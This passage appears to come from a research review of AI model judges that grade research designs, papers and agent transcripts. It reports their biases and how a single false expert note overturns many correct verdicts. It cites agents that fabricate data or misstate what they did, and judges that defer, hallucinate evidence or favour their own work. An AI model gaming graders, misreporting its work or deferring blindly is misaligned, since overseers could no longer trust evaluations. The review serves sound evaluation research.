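The flaws fall into eight categories. The most common is a confounded comparison (20.5%), where something else changes along with the factor under study. In other cases, the measure does not match the claim, one method gets an unfair advantage such as extra tuning, or the set-up removes the situation in which the proposed mechanism would help. Some experiments rely on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold (7.8%). The remaining categories are uninformative comparisons, circular evaluations and data leakage (2.8%).

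### Accuracy in one order and in both

The judge reads the research question and both proposals, then chooses the proposal with the sounder methods. It sees each pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Accuracy per order is the share of all presentations in which the judge chooses the original, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy in both orders is the share of pairs for which it chooses the original both times, so guessing gives 25%. A judge that always chose the first proposal would score 50% per order and 0% in both orders.

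The two scores are related:

accuracy per order = accuracy in both orders + s/2

Here s is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in exactly one order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% per order but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders, so s is about 46%. Its choice therefore depended on which proposal came first in nearly half of the pairs. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, s was about 14%.

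The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were correct in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs, and scored 86% to 88% when each order was scored separately. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. If refusals count as errors, Fable 5's score falls to 73.5%.

When a judge got a pair right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that reading the flawed version first may distort how the judge sees the original. Even on pairs that a judge got right in both orders, several models, especially the Opus ones, were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second.

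### Why judges choose flawed designs

Judges that chose the flawed design had often noticed the flaw. One saw that the captions in an experiment leaked some information about the correct answers, but it called the leak minor and preferred that design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Disclosure helps a reader spot the problem but doesn't fix it. Another judge favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field, and marked the original down as less standard.

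Other judges mistook extra procedural detail for rigour or repeated the flawed proposal's own justification. One supported its choice with an incorrect quotation that it claimed to remember from the original paper. A judge could also contradict itself when the order of the proposals changed. One flawed proposal left failures out of its win rate, and a judge called this a red flag when the original came first but wrote that it solved the problem perfectly when the original came second.

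An invalid report on the clinic trial could have the same appeal. Suppose the agent writes, "We compared 500 patients with 500 patients using a two-sample test of proportions, the standard method for this outcome, and note that allocation was by clinic." The sentence is specific, the test is conventional, and the agent has disclosed the allocation by clinic, which makes the test wrong.

These are selected examples, so they do not show how common each reason is. An experiment on 896 of the harder pairs gives some support to the idea that judges often recognise a flaw but give it too little weight. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the flaw's category. They also improved when given separate critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, with no hint that either had been altered. Naming the category also narrows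 the search, so part of that gain may come from finding flaws the judge would otherwise have missed.

A judge might also choose correctly for reasons unrelated to the flaw. To test for this, Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 compare the judges' reasoning with the hidden description of the flaw in the 8,781 cases where one of 19 models was right in exactly one order. In 85.5% of cases, the judge identified the altered element and correctly explained why it was a problem. In 14.4%, it identified the element but gave a different reason, and it found no flaw in only eight cases.

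The eight are less impressive than they look, because a judge can easily see where two nearly identical texts differ. The 85.5% is more informative. A judge that was right in one order had usually explained the flaw correctly, yet it chose the flawed design in the other order. Ebadian and colleagues did not check the pairs that a judge got right in both orders, which make up the 78%. Those choices probably rest on the flaw at least as often.

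### What moves the scores up or down

Some of the planted flaws are not flaws, which lowers the scores. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, most chosen because strong models had failed on them. After adjusting for this selection, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid (interval 81% to 91%). For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer thought that the altered design was a legitimate alternative or that its effect depended on unstated assumptions.

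Reviewers rejected about a third of the pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 all failed, but only 7% of the pairs that all three solved. These figures imply that the three models averaged about 69% in both orders on the whole benchmark and would average about 74% on the valid pairs alone.

The 86% may be too high. Each reviewer first chose a design without knowing which one was the original, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real. In 46 of the 73 reviews where the reviewer had first preferred the flawed design, the reviewer then judged the flaw to be real. Some of those reviewers had presumably missed a real flaw at first, but a persuasive description could also have led some to accept a flaw that wasn't real.

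Removing the easy pairs also lowers the scores below what the same judges would get on all the flaws the process generated. The automatic checks probably raise the scores. A model had to classify each flaw as detectable, so the benchmark may lack flaws that models cannot recognise even when given a description.

The pair format raises the scores because the judge knows that one design is worse and can see where the two differ. An auditor normally has one analysis, which may be sound. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models score each proposal alone, from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original's average score was higher. Every model's accuracy was 4 to 19 points below its accuracy per order. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

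The 78% is not the share of flawed analyses a judge would catch, which is likely lower. A judge that scored the original 74 and the flawed version 72 would count as correct, but an auditor who accepted any score above 70 would pass both.

### Finding an error in a whole paper

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) sets a task closer to an audit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed the main claims of machine learning papers from a 2025 conference, then altered passages in each paper to undermine one claim. Five models then read the complete altered papers and, for each paper, returned up to ten passages that might contain serious errors, most serious first. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each, and some original papers appear twice with different errors. The table shows how often at least one returned passage matched the planted error.

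| Model | First passage | First three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Some of GPT 5's lead comes from making more guesses, since it typically returned nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four. The low scores for the first passage may be partly unfair, because a published paper can contain a real error more serious than the planted one. But a model got credit for pointing to the right passage even if it misunderstood the flaw.

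The filtering made the task much harder. Each of the two models that planted the errors also tried to find the ones it had planted, and Xi and colleagues discarded any it found. Only 7% of the errors GPT 5 planted survived this and the earlier filters. Human annotators checked 118 of the final errors and judged 110 valid, so most of the difficulty does not come from faulty items.

One surviving error was in a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubled a score that helped determine who reviewed it. The altered version added only 0.1 to the score, which would often be too little to change an assignment. The paper still reported that colluders got up to 30% of the papers they wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not flag the formula, and Grok 4 listed it sixth. The formula looks reasonable by itself, so to catch the error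 a judge has to work out the formula's effect and compare it with a result reported elsewhere in the paper.

Newer systems do much better on whole papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them with a single prompt and 71.6% when software led it through each paper one passage at a time, with a running summary of definitions and claims. For faulty reasoning, the rate rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, probably because such errors often depend on passages that are far apart. The *FLAWS* results therefore reflect older models and strict filtering as well as the difficulty of searching a paper.

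A judge may also miss a flaw because nobody asked it to look for one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made small edits to papers so that the results no longer supported the claims, then asked automatic reviewers for ordinary reviews. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, tone or attention to soundness.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, compared two prompts for Claude Code running on Opus 4.7. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, the agent found 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 34% in machine learning papers. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 61% and 73%. It also wrote and ran code to check the papers' numbers, which it had not done with the short prompt.

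### A leaking split that every model found

Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a published paper with a flaw that nobody had planted. That paper describes a system that recognises ten body gestures in drone video so that people can signal to a rescue drone. The data came from six members of a laboratory. The system was trained on 90% of the data and was 99% accurate on the remaining 10%.

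If the split was random, as the description suggests, frames of the same person ended up in both the training and test data. The system could then have learned how these six people move, and the 99% would not show how well it works for someone new. A sound approach would be to train the system on five people and test it on the sixth. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 all identified this problem.

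This is good evidence that current models have learned about this kind of leakage, but weak evidence that they would find it unprompted. Varga asked the models whether the procedure was free from data leakage and directed them to the results where signs of it might appear. The test also did not include a similar paper with a sound split, so a model that always reported leakage would have done just as well.

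### Which flaws are easy and which are hard

Models find contradictions within a text fairly easily. Xi and colleagues found that the errors their filters had removed included trivial mistakes in mathematics, statements that contradicted each other, obviously unworkable methods and violations of well-known principles. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best systems found 91% of planted numerical errors, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. That study did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments, so its detection rates are weak evidence of whether a judge can recognise a badly chosen method.

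Flaws are harder to find when each part of the analysis looks reasonable and the problem lies in how the parts fit together, as with the colluding reviewers. Model judges can also fail to flag a familiar flaw if it comes with a plausible justification.

Missing information may be the hardest flaw for model judges to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. From one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that some measures or exclusions might have gone unreported.

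A judge that catches more errors can also raise more false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues did check comments on unaltered papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% were clearly wrong. Comments on mathematics were wrong much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

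In the clinic trial, a judge would probably catch the error if the report stated that the researchers randomized clinics and the prompt included a question about clustering. If the agent left out that statement, the report would appear to describe a trial of 1,000 individually randomized patients, for which a standard error of 0.02 is correct. A judge with only the report would have to request details of how the researchers allocated the programme. A judge that could open the data might notice that all 50 patients at each clinic were in the same group.

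## What changes a judge's verdict when the work stays the same

In a perturbation experiment, the tester keeps the work fixed, changes one feature that doesn't affect its quality, and counts how often the judge's verdict changes. A good judge's verdict should change when the tester plants a flaw in the work, but not when only an irrelevant feature changes. For example, a tester could show a judge the same invalid report on the clinic trial twice, adding a line the second time that says a senior statistician wrote it. The line doesn't change the standard error, so the verdict should stay the same.

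The count of changed verdicts needs a baseline, because judges also vary from run to run. If a judge changes its verdict on 8% of unchanged reports and on 12% when the line appears, the line probably accounts for only about four percentage points.

### The order of the candidates

Position bias is a tendency to favour work because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described it in judges of chatbot answers, along with biases towards longer answers and towards a judge's own answers, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

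*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Each judge saw pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, and the study measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a question does not expose this bias, because a biased judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) both had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95.

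A difference near zero can also hide many order-dependent verdicts. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders on 20% of pairs and the second answer in both orders on another 20%, the two cancel out, even though order determined the verdict on 40% of pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) therefore measures the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same position in both orders. When judges had to choose one of two summaries, that share ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

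The bias also depends on the task, so measuring it on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict it on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a difference of only 0.041 on chatbot answers. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected its choice on 908 pairs. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost unbiased on chatbot answers, yet it got nearly half of the Tampered ML pairs right in only one order.

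A tester can reduce the effect of order by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and discarding the verdict if the two disagree. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Little is lost by discarding these verdicts, because they are less accurate than the rest. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs where swapping left the verdict unchanged, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where it changed the verdict. The remaining verdicts are still often wrong, so swapping is more useful for finding unreliable verdicts than for making a judge reliable.

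The order of the criteria in a rubric can affect the verdict, even when an auditor grades one analysis at a time and there are no candidates to swap. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the criteria changed which candidate came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. Shuffling the criteria across several calls removes the systematic part of this effect, although agreement with human ratings did not necessarily improve much.

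### Length

Length bias, a preference for longer work regardless of its content, seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues cite large effects in research from 2023, but they found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the answers differed in quality as well as length. If the longer answers were worse on average, a preference for length could go unnoticed.

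Padding an answer with repeated sentences is a cleaner test. KC (2026) did this in *BabelJudge* with one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English judgements (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. The English rate was lower than the 18.5% rate at which the judge chose the worse English version across all five kinds of damage KC tried. These figures are rough because they come from ten original answers per language.

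Letting the judge reason before it answers appears to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), average consistency under changes in length rose from 73.9 to 83.5 when the researchers turned reasoning on. Another remedy uses regression to estimate what the preferences would have been if the answers were equally long. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) credits this method to Dubois and colleagues. It suits ranking models better than judging one analysis. A report on the clinic trial may also be longer because it includes a useful check with clinic averages, and correcting for length would take away credit it deserves.

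### A judge's own work

Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own work beyond what its quality justifies. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked it to models' ability to recognise their own summaries. It is hard to detect because a strong model's work may be better. A judge that prefers its own analyses 70% of the time shows no bias if they are better 70% of the time.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" score, which stands for the true quality, from the score a judge gives its own response. This accounts for differences in quality but doesn't show why a judge overrates its own work. Suppose a judge ignores clustering when it analyses the clinic trial, then approves its own report. It may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to recognise the mistake, in which case it would approve anyone's report that made it.

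Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

The judge compares each of two equally invalid reports, its own and another model's, with the same better report. If it picks its own over the better report 35% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, only the difference of five percentage points is self-preference.

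They applied this to 16 models and the methods of four earlier studies. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some models still showed bias. Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time on a reading test, and 6.5 points of that remained after accounting for this difficulty. For Gemma 2 9B on general instructions, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained.

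Those were mostly older models, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) reports results for ten recent ones. Seven rated their own selections above those of other models, and the gap was significant for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. After controlling for quality, the researchers found no significant self-preference overall, though judges varied considerably. Labels naming the author shifted scores in both directions.

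The evidence from rubric grading is less favourable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges wrongly favour their own outputs. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.48 even among the outputs that judges found most predictable, so familiar wording does not explain all of the bias. It rose to 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised as its own. Hiding the author's name removes the effect of the label, but a judge may still recognise its own style.

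Replacing the judge with a different model from the same developer may not be enough to remove its bias towards its own work. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. A judge from another developer should help more, but the gain is probably limited. Roytburg and colleagues found that, on average, only about a tenth of the apparent bias was specific to the judge's own work, and a new judge that finds the same questions hard will make many of the same errors. A second auditor would still be useful where one model served as both analyst and auditor, as in Bertran and colleagues' study, because it would show whether that model keeps its advantage when a different model does the audit.

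### Claimed authority and earlier verdicts

Deference to authority means giving weight to who wrote or approved the work instead of to the evidence in it. By 2024, researchers had found that judges favour answers that cite authoritative sources. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which fake references swayed both model judges and people.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes experiments that changed only the stated source of an answer. Judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown source's. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label (typically 0% of the time and rarely above 2%), so reading a judge's reasons will not reveal this bias. A tester has to hide the label, or vary it and compare the verdicts.

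Scores left in the prompt from a previous evaluation can also pull a judge's new scores towards them, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect, though the researchers tried them with only one combination of model and task. This favours deleting old scores over telling the judge to ignore them.

### A false note to a judge with tools

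*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier verdict matters less to an agentic judge, which can check the work for itself. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version of Claude Opus, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each had the agent's full transcript and tools for examining the result. The five datasets covered organising files, changing databases, answering questions from the web, working in a computer terminal and fixing software bugs. Programmatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded.

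In the uncued arm, each judge assessed a run three times and the researchers took the majority verdict. In the cued arm, they did the same after adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. Without giving evidence, it stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident either that the agent had met all the requirements or that some were unmet. The researchers chose whichever claim contradicted the uncued verdict. A harmful flip is a correct uncued verdict that became wrong in the cued arm.

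| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Average rate over the five datasets | Accuracy after harmful flips | Accuracy after harmful and helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 76.3% | 287 of 747 | 40% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 74.7% | 78 of 731 | 17% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 | 39% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 | 27% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

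One false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, averaged over the datasets. Individual results ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on databases, where the note overturned 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Claude Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but the least accurate once its overturned verdicts were counted as errors.

Claude Sonnet's low rate may partly reflect a preference for its own work, because it produced the agent runs in the software and terminal datasets. It was still more resistant than Claude Opus on the other three datasets. The experiment did not have the judges assess the same work a second time without a note, so an unknown part of each rate is ordinary variation between runs. This matters more for a weaker note, in which someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought the agent might not have finished.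 After reading it, judges reversed 11% of their correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% after the confident note.

### Wording, source and direction

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible errors. They recorded which errors it left unmarked without a note. The score is the percentage of those errors that it marked once they added a note.

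| Feature varied | Result |
|---|---|
| States that the errors are present / asks the judge to check for them | 65% / 22% |
| Source: domain expert / reviewer / none named | 80% / 69% / 62% |
| Source: automated checker / earlier model judge | 54% / 38% |
| Confidence: definitely / likely / appears / possibly | 62% / 41% / 35% / 22% |

These figures measure changes in the judge's verdicts, but not whether the verdicts were correct, because nobody had established which errors each run contained. They come from one judge, but the differences are large. Anyone who writes instructions for a judge can apply the first row by asking whether the standard error allows for clustering instead of stating that it doesn't. The note's position also mattered. Its effect was 77% in the judge's instructions and 43% as a message at the end of the agent's transcript.

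False notes of failure generally overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success: 61% versus 34% on databases, 50% versus 18% on files, 53% versus 14% on web questions and 28% versus 5% in the terminal. On software bugs they overturned a smaller share, 21% versus 36%. An approving note on an invalid analysis of the clinic trial would be a false note of success, which usually had less effect, but it could still lead a judge to pass the analysis.

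### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three mechanisms by comparing each judge's cued and uncued transcripts.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it because of the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still failed the run because it deferred to the expert.

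A judge hallucinates when it invents evidence or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that the agent had worked in the wrong folder, although the judge's own check had shown that the folder was correct.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops before the decisive check. In one case, an agent was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own table of 12 instead. When the judge was given a note that the work was complete, it never queried the original tables and scored the work 95 out of 100 for completeness. Without the note, it queried those tables, discovered the substitution and gave a score of 25.

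Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of harmful flips in the two Claude judges, while the other two judges' failures were spread more evenly. Three language models assigned these labels, so the researchers also had three people classify 97 flips without seeing the models' labels. The people attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models agreed with the human majority on 74% of cases but reported hallucination 26 times, compared with nine times for the people. This is good evidence that over-trust is the main mechanism, but hallucination is probably less common than the models reported.

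The Claude judges flipped their verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the other two judges flipped less often in such runs. This doesn't mean that the extra steps caused the Claude judges' flips, since difficult cases may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### Warnings, checklists and removing the note

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet. The table also shows helpful flips, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict.

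| Remedy | Harmful flips: before / after | Helpful flips: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning not to defer to a stated verdict | 18% / 5% | 30% / 12% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 18% / 16% | 30% / 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 18% / 8% | 30% / 13% |
| Second pass that reviews failing verdicts | 18% / 16% | 30% / 29% |

The warning worked best and takes almost no effort to add, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. It may be less effective against an influence that nobody anticipated.

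About a third of the helpful verdict flips came from better investigation, which is a reason not to simply hide earlier reviews. In one case, a judge could not open a web page and assumed that the agent's claim about it was true. After reading a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy and showed that the claim was false.

Their own accuracy figures still favour removing a note like this one for three of the four judges. Claude Opus scored 76.3% without it and 62.3% with it, even after the helpful flips. Real reviews are right more often than a note written to contradict the judge, though. If a reviewer is right with probability r, independently of the judge, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing, the notes raise accuracy when

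r > harmful flips / (harmful flips + helpful flips)

The reviewer would have to be right more than about 66% of the time (287/437) for Claude Opus, and more than 49% for Claude Sonnet. Even a good reviewer's note means that the judge's agreement with the reviewer is no longer independent evidence. Removing the note keeps the judge's verdict independent, and the tester can compare it with the reviewer's afterwards.

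### Padded transcripts and wrong arguments

Transcripts can also mislead a judge. KC's *BabelJudge* proposes taking a correct transcript, damaging it in one of nine ways, and asking a judge to choose between the two versions. One kind of damage repeats steps that add nothing, which tests for a preference for longer transcripts. Other kinds change or remove an argument, meaning a value the agent passes to a tool. Argument blindness is KC's term for missing such a change. In the clinic trial, for example, clustering the regression's standard errors by "patient_id" instead of "clinic_id" would make the method invalid but leave the transcript nearly identical.

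*BabelJudge* defines these tests but reports no results for transcripts, so it gives no evidence of how common either bias is. It measures only Qwen2.5-7B's judgements of ordinary text.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests a remedy for wrong arguments. A separate model works out from the history what the value should be, without seeing the value the agent used, and the judge compares the agent's value with this reference. The best version scored 96.0 with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, and the gain came from the reference, not from extra reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong value from the same task, the judges tended to follow it, so the remedy depends on the reference being right.

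### What a bias bound guarantees

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a mathematical limit on the effect of any bias that a tester can measure. The tester chooses a type of perturbation, such as reformatting, and measures how much it moves the judge's scores. A program then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that

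P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

Here D is the set of work, D′ is the same set after a random perturbation of one item, M gives the list of adjusted scores, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. With a tolerance τ of 0.5 and a failure probability δ of 0.01, the perturbation will move the scores by more than 0.5 at most 1% of the time. In tests with four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

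The guarantee applies only to that set of work, and only to the chosen perturbations and any unknown bias whose effect is no larger than theirs. It can also fail if the tester uses too few samples and underestimates the perturbations' effect. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A judge would easily satisfy the bound if it approved every analysis that ignored clustering, regardless of how the report was formatted.

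A small change in the adjusted scores is also less useful than it sounds. Suppose a judge gives a sound analysis 8 and an invalid one 6, and reformatting can move either score by 3. Shrinking every score's distance from the centre to a tenth reduces the possible movement to 0.3, but it also reduces the gap between the analyses to 0.2, so reformatting can still reverse their order. The proof allows the tester to add as little noise as they like, so when a judge is too sensitive to meet the bound, shrinking is what brings its scores within the bound. The method shows that small differences in score mean little, but it can't make the judge better at telling sound work from unsound.

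### When the judge knows the expected answer

A judge may ignore errors in the reasoning behind an answer because the answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists this among known biases as "fallacy oversight".

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice flawed reasoning when the answer stays the same. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and removed a step, shuffled the steps, made the argument circular or deleted a premise from the question. They left the answers unchanged. Nine models, each of which solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, then graded the solutions. GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting it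 with an equation it did not contain.

The researchers also took solutions that four open models had wrongly accepted and changed only the answer, to a wrong number. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. The judges were right to reject solutions with wrong answers, but they had accepted the same flawed reasoning when the answer was right. Some of the flaws were debatable, since a missing step may be obvious, and human graders were also close to chance on missing steps.

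Those judges did not receive the answer, but they could work it out. Yeadon and colleagues tested what happens when a judge is given one. On their physics solutions, the true answer helped judges detect errors mainly when the solution's final answer was wrong, which a judge can notice without following the reasoning. It brought no comparable gain when the final answer was right but the reasoning was faulty. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, error detection was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer.

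*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that even strong judges often disregard a supplied answer that conflicts with what they already believe, especially about well-known subjects. This offers little protection against a misleading answer in data analysis, where the judge seldom knows anything about the result beforehand.

No study appears to have run this test on statistical methods. Zhang and Branson's judges caught more faults with a reference, but they received a full reference solution, not just its result. The clinic trial would suit a direct test, because the valid and invalid analyses both estimate a difference of 0.05. A tester could show judges each report with and without a statement that 0.05 is correct. That statement gives no information about clustering, so if judges accepted the invalid report more often after reading it, they would be excusing the method because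 of the answer. Until someone runs such a test, the physics results are a good reason to have the judge grade the method before showing it the expected answer.

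## Combining programmatic checks, model judges and human review

Most evaluations use more than one grader, so they need a rule for combining the verdicts. A weighted sum adds up the graders' scores, counting some more than others. A gate rejects any analysis that fails a particular check, however well it does elsewhere. A cascade starts with a cheap grader and sends the cases it can't settle to a more expensive one. The rule can matter as much as the graders, because an invalid analysis that a gate would reject can still score high under a weighted sum.

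### Weighted sums

*DSAEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 641 data science problems, most of them with no single correct answer. Two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, score each agent's reasoning, code and result out of 10, and the total is

total = 0.3 × reasoning + 0.3 × code + 0.4 × result

The reasoning score covers whether the agent's method suits the problem, regardless of the final number. An agent that scores 2 for reasoning and full marks for code and result would get 7.6, which is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's average of 7.3 across the benchmark.

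The researchers re-ranked their 13 models under seven other sets of weights. The rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.94, even when only the code counted. This is probably because models that do well on one part tend to do well on the others. The weights can still determine whether a single analysis passes, since its method may be much worse than its code.

Three doctoral candidates also scored all 641 of Gemini 3 Pro's runs. Their scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.89 for the result, but only 0.77 for reasoning and 0.76 for code, so the judges were less reliable on the parts that concern method. These correlations may be slightly high, because the researchers had already used the same human scores to drop a third judge.

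Wu and Sun (2027), in *AutoXRD*, put a gate in front of their sum. Their agents analyse X-ray and neutron diffraction patterns to work out what a powder is made of and how its crystals are structured. Code first checks that the agent really ran the analysis it reports and that the results are physically possible. A run that fails either check scores zero, which happened to 46 of 340 runs. The others get

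score = 0.15 × files + 0.55 × numbers + 0.30 × judge

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The first covers whether the required files are valid, the second covers numerical accuracy, and the third is the assessment of the science by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model judge. If the judge finds a fatal error, meaning one that invalidates the main conclusion or the workflow, the third part can't exceed 0.25.

Suppose a run passes the gate with perfect files, 0.9 for its numbers and a fatal error. Its score is

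0.15 × 1.0 + 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.72

That is higher than the average score for seven of the ten models in the study. With a perfect assessment from the judge, the same run would have scored 0.945, so the fatal error lowers its score by less than a quarter. The gate doesn't prevent this, because an invalid method can produce physically possible numbers. In the clinic trial, the agent that ignored clustering estimated the difference correctly, so a grader that used this formula and compared only the estimate would give it up to 0.775.

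In any weighted sum like this, an analysis that scores zero for its method can still score up to 1 minus the method's weight. With a pass mark of 0.7, the method would need more than 30% of the weight to stop such an analysis from passing. Giving a zero overall for any fatal error is simpler, but then a single mistaken flag from the judge would give a sound analysis a zero.

### Gates

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluates agents that handle airline bookings and online orders. The original benchmark, τ-bench, mainly checks whether the agent reached the right outcome. Cao and colleagues added six yes-or-no questions, with GPT-5 as the judge: did the agent follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions? A single "no" turned a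 success into a failure, and the researchers call such cases "corrupt success".

| Model | Retail success: original / gated | Airline success: original / gated | Corrupt share of successes: retail / airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% / 58% | 60% / 44% | 27% / 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% / 27% | 48% / 30% | 56% / 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% / 16% | 40% / 9% | 76% / 78% |

These results, from March 2026, show that a gate can change which model scores higher. Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on the original retail measure but lower on the gated one. The gate also made the agents look much less dependable. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks under the original rule but on only 24% under the gate, and no other model did better.

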